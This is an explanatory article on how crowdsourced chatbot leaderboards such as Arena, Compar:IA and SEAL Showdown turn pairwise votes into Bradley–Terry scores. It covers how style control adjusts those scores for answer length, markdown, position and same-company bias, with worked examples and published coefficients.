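# Style, length and formatting biases in crowdsourced chatbot votes

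## How votes become a model's score

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two chatbots answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical procedure then turns hundreds of thousands of these choices into one score per chatbot. Developers cite the rankings, and some buyers use them to choose products.

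The facts in an answer can sway a voter, but so can its length, bold type, bullet points and tone. Since 2024, some operators of chatbot voting sites have published adjusted rankings that try to remove the effect of length and formatting, a technique they call style control. Researchers disagree about whether the adjustment removes a bias or discards part of what made the answers good.

### The platforms

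The largest of these sites is Arena. LMSYS, a research collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, opened it as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Voting began in April, and on 3 May LMSYS's introductory blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), gave ratings for nine models based on about 4,700 votes. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and continued as LMArena. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It became Arena in early 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* still refers to the LMArena website on 21 January and mentions the completed move to the new one on 10 March. When it announced the new name, Arena claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

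The French government runs a smaller arena, Compar:IA, which it opened to the public in October 2024 to collect preference data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of the data was in French. The site has published its own ranking since November 2025. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, started a third ranking, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025.

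### One battle, from prompt to vote

In an Arena battle, a visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep talking to both before voting. In the version that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, the visitor has four choices: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next prompt, even in the same chat (Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). The ranking excludes votes cast while the names are showing and votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves (Arena's *FAQ*).

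Hiding the models' names keeps brand reputation out of the vote, but the answers' appearance can still influence voters.

Arena discards some votes before it computes anything. In July 2025 it strengthened two existing filters, one that drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes) and one that thins out the most frequently repeated prompts (about 10% of votes). In September 2025 it added a filter against users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Since 12 May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into a battle partway through. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder.

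Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation and asks the user to compare answers from the current model and another model, with both identities hidden. The user can choose left, right, both good or both bad, and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

### Who votes

Most arena voters are unpaid volunteers asking their own questions. Arena offers them free use of models that would otherwise cost money. According to Termignon and colleagues, Compar:IA offers no payment, badges or user rankings, and it does not ask for an account. Schools and universities use it heavily, which may be why science and education make up about 32% of its prompt topics. SEAL Showdown admits only registered, verified users with one account each. Of these users, 88.6% have a college degree, and the median age is 31.

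Voters get no definition of "better". Chiang and colleagues asked them to compare answers instead of grading them because they thought it too difficult to hold so many strangers to one rubric. A vote might therefore rest on a careful check of the facts or on a glance, and the record looks the same either way.

The votes are also unevenly spread among voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Arena's public log of about 1.8 million battles from April 2023 to August 2024. In its main sample, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. An identifier comes from a network address, so it only roughly stands for a person. In SEAL Showdown, by contrast, users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of comparisons.

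### From votes to strengths

A fair score has to account for which opponents a model beat as well as how often it won, because models face different opponents. Arena deliberately pairs models of similar ability more often, since the outcomes of those battles are more uncertain. Many of a strong model's battles are therefore against other strong models, which pulls its win rate towards one half.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, does this by giving every competitor a single number, its strength. If chatbot A has strength *a* and chatbot B has strength *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

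P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0% and 100%. Equal strengths give 50%. As A's advantage grows, the probability rises steeply at first and then flattens out towards 100%.

Win odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that A beats B are *a* − *b*. This makes Bradley–Terry a logistic regression in which each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right and 0 in every other column.

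The strengths come from fitting this formula to all the votes together. For any trial set of strengths, the penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice, so confident wrong predictions get the largest penalties. The computer adjusts all the strengths to minimize the average penalty.

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 matchups against model B. If the trial strengths are equal, the average penalty is 0.69. A gap of 1.5, which predicts that A wins 82% of the time, gives a higher penalty of 0.74. The penalty is lowest, at 0.65, when the gap is 0.575, where the formula predicts the 64% that occurred. This win rate can be read directly from the tally when there are only two models. The same procedure also works for a hundred models, where it finds the set of strengths that best fits all the matchups at once.

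The fit can also predict results between models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time. The two gaps in strength add up to 1.15 in log-odds, which gives A odds of 3.16 to 1 against C, or a 76% chance of winning. If voters later prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no set of three strengths can reproduce all three results, because one number per model cannot express that A is unusually weak against C. The fit then settles on a compromise.

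Voters do not always pick a winner. In the Arena log, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Scale AI counts both of its no-winner options as half a win for each side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) excluded ties and kept the 137,293 French Compar:IA battles with a clear winner.

### The points scale

Strengths in log-odds are awkward to read, so the sites convert them into points on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. An Arena score is a model's Bradley–Terry strength on a scale where a 400-point gap means tenfold win odds. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so one unit of log-odds is worth 400 / 2.303 = 173.7 points. For the pair above:

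- a win rate of 64% means odds of 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78;
- the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.575;
- 0.575 × 173.7 comes to about 100 points.

The same arithmetic gives the other gaps that a reader is likely to meet on a leaderboard.

| Gap in points | Win odds | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76.0% |
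| 400 | 10.00 | 90.9% |

Score gaps between the top models are often small. On Scale AI's first leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat led second-placed Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points. By the formula, that lead corresponds to voters preferring Claude Opus 4.1 in roughly 47 comparisons out of 100.

Predictions depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 500 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged. Each site therefore has to choose a reference point for its scale. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average model to 1000, while Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick to 1000, so a score of 1100 on one site can't be compared directly with 1100 on another.

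A score also does not show whether the answers were good. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters were getting harder to please, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This stability is a good reason to base a ranking on comparisons, but it also means that a high score is high only relative to the other models.

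Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models with long histories do not dominate the fit. Because a finite number of votes leaves each score uncertain, Arena also publishes a rank spread next to each rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst rank is calculated the same way, counting from the bottom of the leaderboard. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied, whatever order they appear in.

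Arena began in 2023 with Elo ratings, the chess system that updates a player's rating after each game. It switched to Bradley–Terry regression because the estimates are statistically better and the regression is easy to extend, since anything measurable about a battle can be added as a column. When Arena began including votes from converted chats, it found that voters there favoured the answer on the left and the model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. It added a column to account for each effect. Style control does the same for length and formatting.

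### Presentation and substance

Substance is what an answer conveys, including whether the facts are right, whether the code runs and whether it deals with the whole question. Presentation is the answer's length, formatting (bold text, headers, lists), emoji and tone. The formatting usually comes from markdown, plain-text marks that chat sites display as headings, bullets and bold type.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced style control on Arena, imagines two models. Model A is accurate and good at code but terse, while Model B is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A ranking with one score per model has to put one above the other, and readers can't tell from the scores why.

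In real answers, presentation is hard to separate from substance. Six numbered steps for resetting a router are easier to follow than the same steps run together in a paragraph. A program that counts list items would measure the numbering as formatting, but the numbering also makes the answer more useful, so a voter who prefers it has not been fooled. Length is even harder to classify, because a longer answer may be padded or may include a step that the shorter one omits.

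The people who build these rankings disagree on how to treat length and formatting. Scale AI describes length, formatting and loading time as superficial and wants their influence removed from the score so that it reflects "underlying capabilities". Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length may reflect real completeness, in which case controlling for it removes some of the quality signal along with the bias. LMSYS conceded a similar point in its own post. Working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and a regression on past votes cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

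### The puzzle of August 2024

GPT-4o-mini, the small and cheap version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, was tied for sixth place on the overall leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's large model, was sixteenth. In a post, LMSYS asked, "Why does Claude rank so low, when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise?" It suspected that response length and markdown were affecting the rankings, and the order changed when it adjusted for both.

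The voters may not have misjudged GPT-4o-mini. Anecdotes come from people who talk about chatbots a good deal, often programmers with difficult problems, and a small model may answer everyday questions about as well as a large one. Scale AI later found something consistent with this on its own site, where most prompts were conversational and fairly easy. Versions of Claude that spent extra computation on reasoning did better on hard prompts but had no consistent advantage overall. GPT-4o-mini's place in the ranking could therefore have come from attractive formatting, from answers that were good enough for the questions people asked, or from both, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Anyone who relies on such a ranking needs to know how many of a model's points come from the way it writes, and whether voters were right to award them.

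## Adjusting the score for length and formatting

Style control adds a few columns to the regression that produces the score. Each column records how much the two answers in a battle differed in one measurable respect, such as length. The regression estimates how strongly each difference is associated with winning, along with the strength of every model. LMSYS described this as giving the length difference its own Arena score, like a model's. A model's adjusted score is its estimated strength, separate from these style effects.

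According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which applies the method to a benchmark called Arena-Hard, style control estimates what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. The result depends on which text the analyst measures, what they count in it and how they express the difference between two counts, all of which they must decide before fitting the model.

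### Measuring what the voter saw

The measurements should describe the two answers as the voter saw them when voting. Stored conversations often include later text because some people keep chatting after they vote. This happened in 15,357 (11.2%) of the Compar:IA battles that Zilinskas and colleagues kept. The researchers cut each conversation at the vote so that they would not explain votes with text written afterwards. In 15,552 battles the user had sent more than one message before voting, and the researchers treated all of a model's replies up to the vote as one answer. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from its own votes by Arena's method, also takes its measurements over every turn of a battle.

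Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Many recent models write out long reasoning before their final answer, and chat sites often hide it. Suppose two models each show the voter 300 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), but one of them first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning. If the reasoning were counted, that model's answer would be nearly eight times as long as the other's, although the voter saw two answers of the same length.

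Compar:IA's public data stores some of this reasoning in a separate field and some inside the answer, between an opening and a closing tag. Zilinskas and colleagues ignored the separate field and deleted everything between paired tags. If a tag was unpaired, they kept only the text before it. The exact rule made little difference. Compared with discarding every answer that contained a tag, theirs kept 86 more battles and lost 7. The rule misses reasoning written without tags, which looks like ordinary text. Their length measure also uses the token counts supplied with the data, not a recount of the cleaned text, so it is accurate for reasoning models only if those counts exclude the hidden reasoning.

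Arena's first version of style control, in August 2024, used four features: the answer's length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and list items. A short program can count the last three by searching for the marks that produce them. The patterns in the Compar:IA study are typical:

- a header is a line that starts with one to six hash signs and a space;
- a bold passage is a stretch of text between two pairs of asterisks;
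- a list item starts with a dash, an asterisk, a plus sign or a number with a full stop, followed by a space.

The same study also counted code blocks and emoji.

These counts are easy to compute and anyone can reproduce them, but they are crude. A bold word and a bold sentence each count as one passage. A Python comment at the start of a line counts as a header unless the program excludes code first. A list of fifteen items counts as one or fifteen, depending on whether the program counts lists or list items. LMSYS used both terms in its post, though its ranking captions specify list elements.

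Analysts can also measure formatting either by the number of marks or by their density. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* includes the density of headers, bold and lists among its features. Suppose one answer has 2,000 tokens and 20 bold passages, and the other has 200 tokens and 2 bold passages. The longer answer has ten times as many bold passages, but the density is the same, so by that measure the answers differ only in length. Counts tend to rise with length, which makes it harder for the regression to separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

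LMSYS pointed out that the same regression could also include words typical of refusals, or features that a language model picks out automatically. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and tone.

### Turning two counts into one difference

The regression takes one number per feature in each battle, positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when answer B does. Plain subtraction would give the right sign, but it would treat a 20-token gap between two essays, where it is trivial, the same as one between two one-line replies, where it is large.

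Arena's formula divides the difference by the total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

LMSYS explained the choice with two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. For 500 against 520 tokens, the formula gives −20 / 1,020, or about −0.02. For 20 against 40 tokens, it gives −20 / 60, or about −0.33. The result depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. An answer twice as long as the other gets 0.33, one three times as long gets 0.5, one ten times as long gets 0.82, and no answer can get more than 1. Arena then standardises the result by dividing it by its standard deviation over all battles, so that one unit stands for a difference of typical size.

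Length-controlled AlpacaEval takes a different approach. Dubois and colleagues developed it in 2024 for a benchmark in which an AI model, not a person, picks the better answer, and they too used a regression to remove the effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues describe Arena's style control as an adaptation of it to the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula is

tanh( (A − B) / σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference A − B, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The curve is almost straight near zero, so small differences pass through nearly unchanged. Large ones flatten out, and beyond a certain point it makes no difference how much longer the longer answer is.

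The Compar:IA study used the simplest of the three formulas, the raw difference divided by its standard deviation. The result has no upper limit, so a few battles between a very long answer and a very short one can strongly influence the fit. To prevent this, Zilinskas and colleagues capped each difference at its 1st and 99th percentiles in their larger models.

The table below shows each formula's result for the same five pairs of answers, assuming that the raw difference in length has a standard deviation of 300 tokens. Arena's column shows values before standardising, which would multiply them all by the same factor.

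| Tokens in A and B | Arena | AlpacaEval | Compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 500 and 520 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 200 and 100 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.67 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Each formula carries an assumption about readers. With Arena's, doubling an answer has the same effect whether it starts at 100 tokens or at 1,000. With Compar:IA's, the effect of another 100 tokens is the same everywhere. AlpacaEval's formula is close to Compar:IA's for small differences and treats all very large differences alike. (Arena's formula is mathematically also a tanh curve, applied to half the logarithm of the ratio A/B instead of to the subtraction.)

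Some evidence supports the proportional view. Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles by answer length and found that the same difference in tokens went with a much larger advantage among short answers than among long ones, roughly as expected if readers judge length in proportion. LMSYS defended its formula with the 20-token example and did not report how well the alternatives fitted the votes.

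Arena's formula works less well for markdown than for length, because many answers contain no markdown. If one answer has a single list item and the other has none, the formula gives (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1. Fifty items against none also gives 1, while fifty against one gives 49 / 51, or about 0.96. A single item against none therefore counts for slightly more than fifty against one. Whenever only one answer has a list, the column records which answer has it but not how many items it contains. Length doesn't have this problem because every answer has at least one token.

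When neither answer has a list, the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the analyst has to choose a value. Zero is the natural choice, since the answers don't differ. Dropping these battles would be a mistake, because they are mostly in plain prose and the ranking would underrepresent that kind of conversation. LMSYS does not state its rule in the post, but it released the code at the same time, so anyone rebuilding the ranking should take the rule from there. Adding 1 to the denominator would avoid the division by zero and also distinguish a one-item list from a long one when the other answer has no list. One item against none would score 0.5, fifty against none would score 0.98, and none against none would score 0.

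### Why coefficients from different sites do not compare

A style coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature, so its size depends on what one standard deviation represents. For length, that is a fixed number of tokens under Compar:IA's formula (300 in the example above) and a ratio under Arena's. If the standard deviation of Arena's relative difference were 0.25, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be about 1.67 times as long.

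No fixed factor converts Arena's length units to Compar:IA's. Adding 300 tokens to a 100-token answer gives a relative difference of 0.6, or 2.4 Arena units under this assumption. Adding 300 tokens to a 3,000-token answer gives 0.05, or about 0.2 Arena units. Each addition is exactly one unit at Compar:IA. A coefficient of 0.2 on one site and 0.1 on the other would therefore not show that the first site's voters care twice as much about length. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with Arena's.

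Smaller choices also change the estimates. When they capped the extreme differences in their own data, the estimated increase in win odds per standard deviation of bold text rose from 19.0% to 22.3%.

A proper comparison would apply one formula to both sets of votes. *RSI Arena* goes part of the way by using Arena's formula and printing its own coefficients beside the ones that Arena published in 2024. But each standard deviation is calculated from that site's own battles, so if one site's models all write answers of similar length, a standard deviation there is a smaller difference in length than on other sites.

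### Fitting style and strength together

Suppose answer A has 600 tokens, four headers, ten bold passages and no lists, while answer B has 300 tokens, no headers, five bold passages and no lists. Style control adds four numbers to the end of this battle's row in the regression. Before standardising, Arena's formula gives 0.33 for length, 1 for headers, 0.33 for bold and 0 for lists.

The formula for the vote is then

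P(A wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

Sigmoid is the logistic function from the plain model. X holds the model columns, β the models' strengths, Z the style columns and γ the style coefficients. For a single battle, the part in brackets is model A's strength minus model B's, plus each style difference multiplied by its coefficient. Fitting estimates the strengths and style coefficients together by minimising the same average penalty as before.

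The regression has to estimate model strengths and style effects together because good models may also have distinctive habits. Suppose a strong model always writes at length and beats a weak, terse one 76% of the time, but voters don't care about length. A regression with only a length column would attribute the whole advantage to length. If it also has a column for each model, it attributes the advantage to the stronger model's strength. The style coefficient then depends mainly on how results change with the difference in style between two models' answers when the same pair meets repeatedly.

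This correction is large in real data. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with 29.1% higher win odds per standard deviation without the model columns, and 11.0% higher odds with them.

A made-up pair shows the arithmetic. Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of the battles in which A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and in 50% of those in which it is one standard deviation shorter. To keep things simple, length is the only style feature and the difference is always one of these two. The log-odds are 0.49 for a win rate of 62% and 0 for a win rate of 50%. Write β for the gap in strength between the two models and γ for the length coefficient:

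- when A is longer, β + γ = 0.49;
- when A is shorter, β − γ = 0.

Both are therefore about 0.245. Model A is somewhat stronger, and being longer helps it about as much as its strength does. (The value is close to the 0.249 that LMSYS fitted for length on Arena in 2024.)

Now suppose that A's answer is longer in 90% of battles. A's overall win rate is then 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 50% = 60.8%. From this rate, the plain model puts A about 76 points ahead. The style-controlled model calculates A's lead from β alone, which gives 0.245 × 173.7, or about 42.5 points. The remaining 34 points are associated with A's longer answers.

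If A had different habits, the raw gap would change and the adjusted one would not:

| Share of battles in which A is longer | A's overall win rate | Raw gap in points | Adjusted gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60.8% | 76.2 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 56.0% | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 51.2% | 8.3 | 42.5 |

The two gaps in the middle row differ slightly, even though neither model has a length advantage, because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

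An adjusted gap of 42.5 points predicts that A would win 56.1% of battles if the two answers were always equally long. In the 90% case, voters choose A 60.8% of the time, so the adjusted score predicts votes on the models' actual answers less accurately than the unadjusted score does. This is by design, since the adjusted score is meant to estimate a hypothetical win rate.

The length column nearly halves the gap but barely improves the fit. In the 90% case, the plain model predicts 60.8% for every battle and gets an average penalty of 0.670, which the length column lowers only to 0.667. Similarly, on Compar:IA, the formatting-controlled model of Zilinskas and colleagues picked the actual winner in 63.5% of battles, and adding length raised this to 63.7%. Individual votes are so hard to predict that a feature can shift scores by dozens of points and still barely help predict who will win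 a given battle.

The example also shows how little one pair of models can establish. If A and B meet 100 times and A's answer is shorter in only ten of them, the 50% figure rests on five wins out of ten, and one different vote would make it 40% or 60%. If A's answer were always longer, the pair's votes couldn't be used to estimate γ. Any γ and score difference that add up to 0.49 would fit them equally well, so length could explain all of A's advantage or none of it.

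The regression avoids this problem by using the same style coefficients for every model, so a model whose style never varies is adjusted with a coefficient estimated from the others. If γ is estimated at 0.245 from A and B's battles, and a third model D beats B 62% of the time with answers that are always one standard deviation longer, D also ends up 42.5 points ahead of B. This is reasonable if voters respond to extra length from D as they do from other models. The adjustment would be too large if D's longer answers were unusually useful, and too small if voters were especially drawn to D's kind of padding.

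The formula also assumes that style effects add up. This would be wrong if, for example, bold text mattered more in an answer that already has headers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested the assumption by adding a column for each of the ten pairs among their five formatting features. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the larger model did not predict winners any better, so they kept the simpler one. They cautioned that the test was weak for particular combinations, because some of the features are rare and tend to appear together.

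Adjusted scores have a margin of error, as plain scores do. The Compar:IA study estimated it by drawing 1,000 random samples from the battles, with replacement, and refitting the model to each. Arena used to do the same, but in July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly identical intervals with far less computing. Compar:IA's data does not identify users, so its intervals treat every battle as independent and may be too narrow if a few people with strong tastes cast many of the votes.

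LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the open-source package behind the site's rankings, so outsiders can run the adjustment themselves. The package treats style features as one case of "contextual features", and its examples include the style-controlled leaderboard.

### Which ranking readers see first

At first, Arena published the adjusted ranking as a supplement to the usual one. A copy of its table saved on Hugging Face in April 2025 still has the plain rank in the first column and the style-controlled rank in the second. xAI's Grok 3 ranked first without the adjustment and third with it. According to *RSI Arena*, the adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025.

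Arena publishes the history of ten rankings. The four for text, questions about images (vision), web search and documents come in two versions, with and without style control. The other six have only one version. They cover web development and the making and editing of images and video, where Markdown counts would make little sense for a picture.

Arena launched its search ranking on 6 August 2025, and on 26 August it announced that this ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It had noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study them first. It did not say what the difference was. The difference may come from citations, since search answers link to their sources and none of the four features counts those links. *RSI Arena* leaves search battles out of its text ranking because answers built on search results differ in style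 from ordinary ones.

Arena could mathematically have estimated separate coefficients for search. But the features were chosen for ordinary chat, and if they leave out something search users respond to, the adjustment could attribute that preference to length or bold text. A style coefficient is also specific to one kind of conversation and one group of voters.

Compar:IA also turns style control on by default, and describes it as removing the influence of response length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the site's rankings with the setting on and off. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 47th in the raw ranking to first in the adjusted one, while Mistral Medium 2508, a French model, fell from second to 28th. A visitor who kept the default setting would have thought GPT-5.3 was the best-liked model on the site.

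### Correcting for position and company

The same technique can remove biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles favoured the left-hand answer and models from the company behind the earlier replies, so Arena had to correct for both biases before counting the votes.

Arena added a column for each effect to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents. The columns' names, *is_direct_battle* and *same_org_indicator*, suggest how they work. The obvious way to code the position column is 1 for every converted battle and 0 for every other. This column would keep the same sign when two models swap sides, unlike the model columns, so its coefficient would measure a bonus for the left-hand model. The company column would be +1 when only the left-hand model comes from the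 company whose model wrote the earlier replies, −1 when only the right-hand one does, and 0 otherwise.

If Arena ignored both biases, the bonus for familiar companies would distort the ranking more than the bonus for the left-hand side. The left-hand bonus mostly cancels out as long as each model appears there about half the time, but the familiarity bonus does not, because companies whose models are popular in one-model chats benefit from it more often. If the familiarity bonus were worth 0.2 in log-odds, or about 35 points, in each battle where it applied, a model that received it in one battle out of five would gain roughly 7 points overall, which is enough to reorder models at the top of a close ranking.

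Not every site needs these corrections. At Compar:IA, the left-hand model won 49.94% of battles with a clear winner, which Zilinskas and colleagues found was not significantly different from 50%.

Adjusting for position is much less controversial than adjusting for length. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, and since Arena draws the models at random, better answers shouldn't appear there more often. The position coefficient is therefore unlikely to reflect differences in quality, whereas a length coefficient may.

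The company bonus is harder to classify. Arena treats it as a bias, and part of it may be familiarity. But the users in these chats were already talking to one company's model before the battle began, and some may have chosen that model because they like how the company's models write. A model from the same company may also continue the conversation more smoothly. The column removes these advantages from the score along with any effect of familiarity.

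## Reading the results for length and markdown

Arena's first style coefficients, from August 2024, are still a good introduction to reading a style-controlled regression because LMSYS fitted the same votes three times: with all four features, with markdown alone, and with length alone. The models behind them are long out of date.

| Feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
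| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

### From a coefficient to points

The coefficients are in log-odds. Raising *e* to the power 0.249 gives 1.283, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that raises the win rate from 50% to 56.2%. A model that would otherwise win 80% of the time rises to 83.7%, a smaller gain because the same change in odds moves the win rate less when one side is already far ahead. On the points scale, the effect is 0.249 × 173.7, or about 43 points.

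The markdown features had much smaller effects than length. One standard deviation was worth about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold. An answer that led by one standard deviation on all four features would gain 56 points, 43 of them from length.

These points apply to a pair of answers, so a model gains all 43 only if its answers are, on average, a full standard deviation longer than its opponents'.

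### Why the markdown figures shrink

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large as in the full fit. Both fits used the same votes, so voters' tastes can't explain the change. Without a separate term for length, the list coefficient included some of the effect that the full fit assigned to length.

Long answers usually contain more markdown. If voters cared about length and not at all about lists, the answer with more list items would still win more often, because it would usually be the longer one. A regression that omitted length would therefore overestimate the effect of lists. In an ordinary linear regression, the overestimate is exactly the length coefficient multiplied by the slope from regressing the length difference on the list difference. In a logistic regression with effects this small, the rule holds approximately.

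The surplus for lists is 0.111 − 0.031 = 0.080. Dividing it by 0.249 gives 0.32, so if two answers had matching headers and bold text, the one that was a standard deviation ahead on lists was typically about a third of a standard deviation ahead on length. The same calculation gives 0.15 for bold and 0.08 for headers.

The estimated effect of length fell much less when markdown was added, from 0.267 to 0.249. The markdown variables had little effect of their own, so little of the effect attributed to length shifted to them.

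Lists may have influenced voters even though the markdown coefficients are small. Adding a list of examples makes an answer longer as well as more structured, and the regression may attribute the effect of both changes to length.

### Later fits with the same formula

When LMArena refitted the regression in April 2025 with emoji and tone added, the length coefficient barely changed. *RSI Arena* is a much smaller comparison, in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and conference and online visitors voted on the results in two rounds. The ratings are based on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals.

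| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | *RSI Arena*, round 1 | *RSI Arena*, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

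In *RSI Arena*, bold text was worth 0.22 in the first round and nothing in the second, while length more than doubled. It is unlikely that visitors changed their minds about bold text within two weeks. With so few votes, the regression can't reliably divide the credit among features that tend to appear together. The total is steadier. The four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, so an answer that led on everything had about the same advantage both times. (Arena's four add up to 0.32 and 0.30, but a standard deviation is a different amount of text on each site.)

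The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. This figure is easy to misread because it doesn't account for which model wrote each answer. One of the lowest-rated chatbots had a median answer length of 61 tokens, so its losses account for some of the 72%.

Liu's (2026) analysis of Arena's own votes, published on a personal blog, has the same weakness but partly corrects for it. Liu predicted the winners of 98,000 battles from eleven text features, without a column for each model, and found that word count was the strongest predictor. When Liu kept only battles between models with overall win rates within 5 percentage points of each other, the word-count coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the advantage of longer answers had come from strong models that also write more.

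In the close battles, the style features ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing which model had written each answer did worse, at 53%, and neither was much use for predicting a vote. These results support a weaker claim than Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

### SEAL Showdown

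Scale AI recruits its voters differently. According to Gu's *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025), they are contributors on Outlier, a platform that Scale runs, and they get free use of a chat application for their own work. They can skip any comparison or opt out of voting altogether. Gu told Bloomberg that voting is unpaid and that contributors regard the free access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

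In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32.3% of the users are in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe, and 64.8% write in English. About 60% had voted three times or fewer. The users vary more by country than by level of education, and all of them had signed up with the same company.

Scale's regression has three style features:

- the difference in the number of tokens;
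- the difference in the number of markdown elements of all kinds, counted together;
- the difference in loading time.

It also has a column for the model the user was already talking to. Scale found that voters preferred answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load, but it published no coefficients for these preferences.

Length is the only feature whose effect size was measured directly. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the two sides are interchangeable, 13% of battles with this length gap had no winner, and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

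A gap of 2,000 tokens is very large, roughly 1,500 English words. Spread evenly over that gap, a 77% win rate comes to about 10 rating points per 100 tokens. Even this overestimates the effect of length, because the win rates don't control for which models wrote the answers. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and they must have won some votes because they are good models.

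For markdown and loading time, Scale reported only how ranks changed when it controlled for one feature at a time. Controlling for markdown alone lifted OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, controlling for loading time dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and controlling for length dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. o3 rose because it often returned plain text, and Scale showed each model's output exactly as the company's interface returned it, so voters on Showdown may have seen a plainer o3 than ChatGPT users did.

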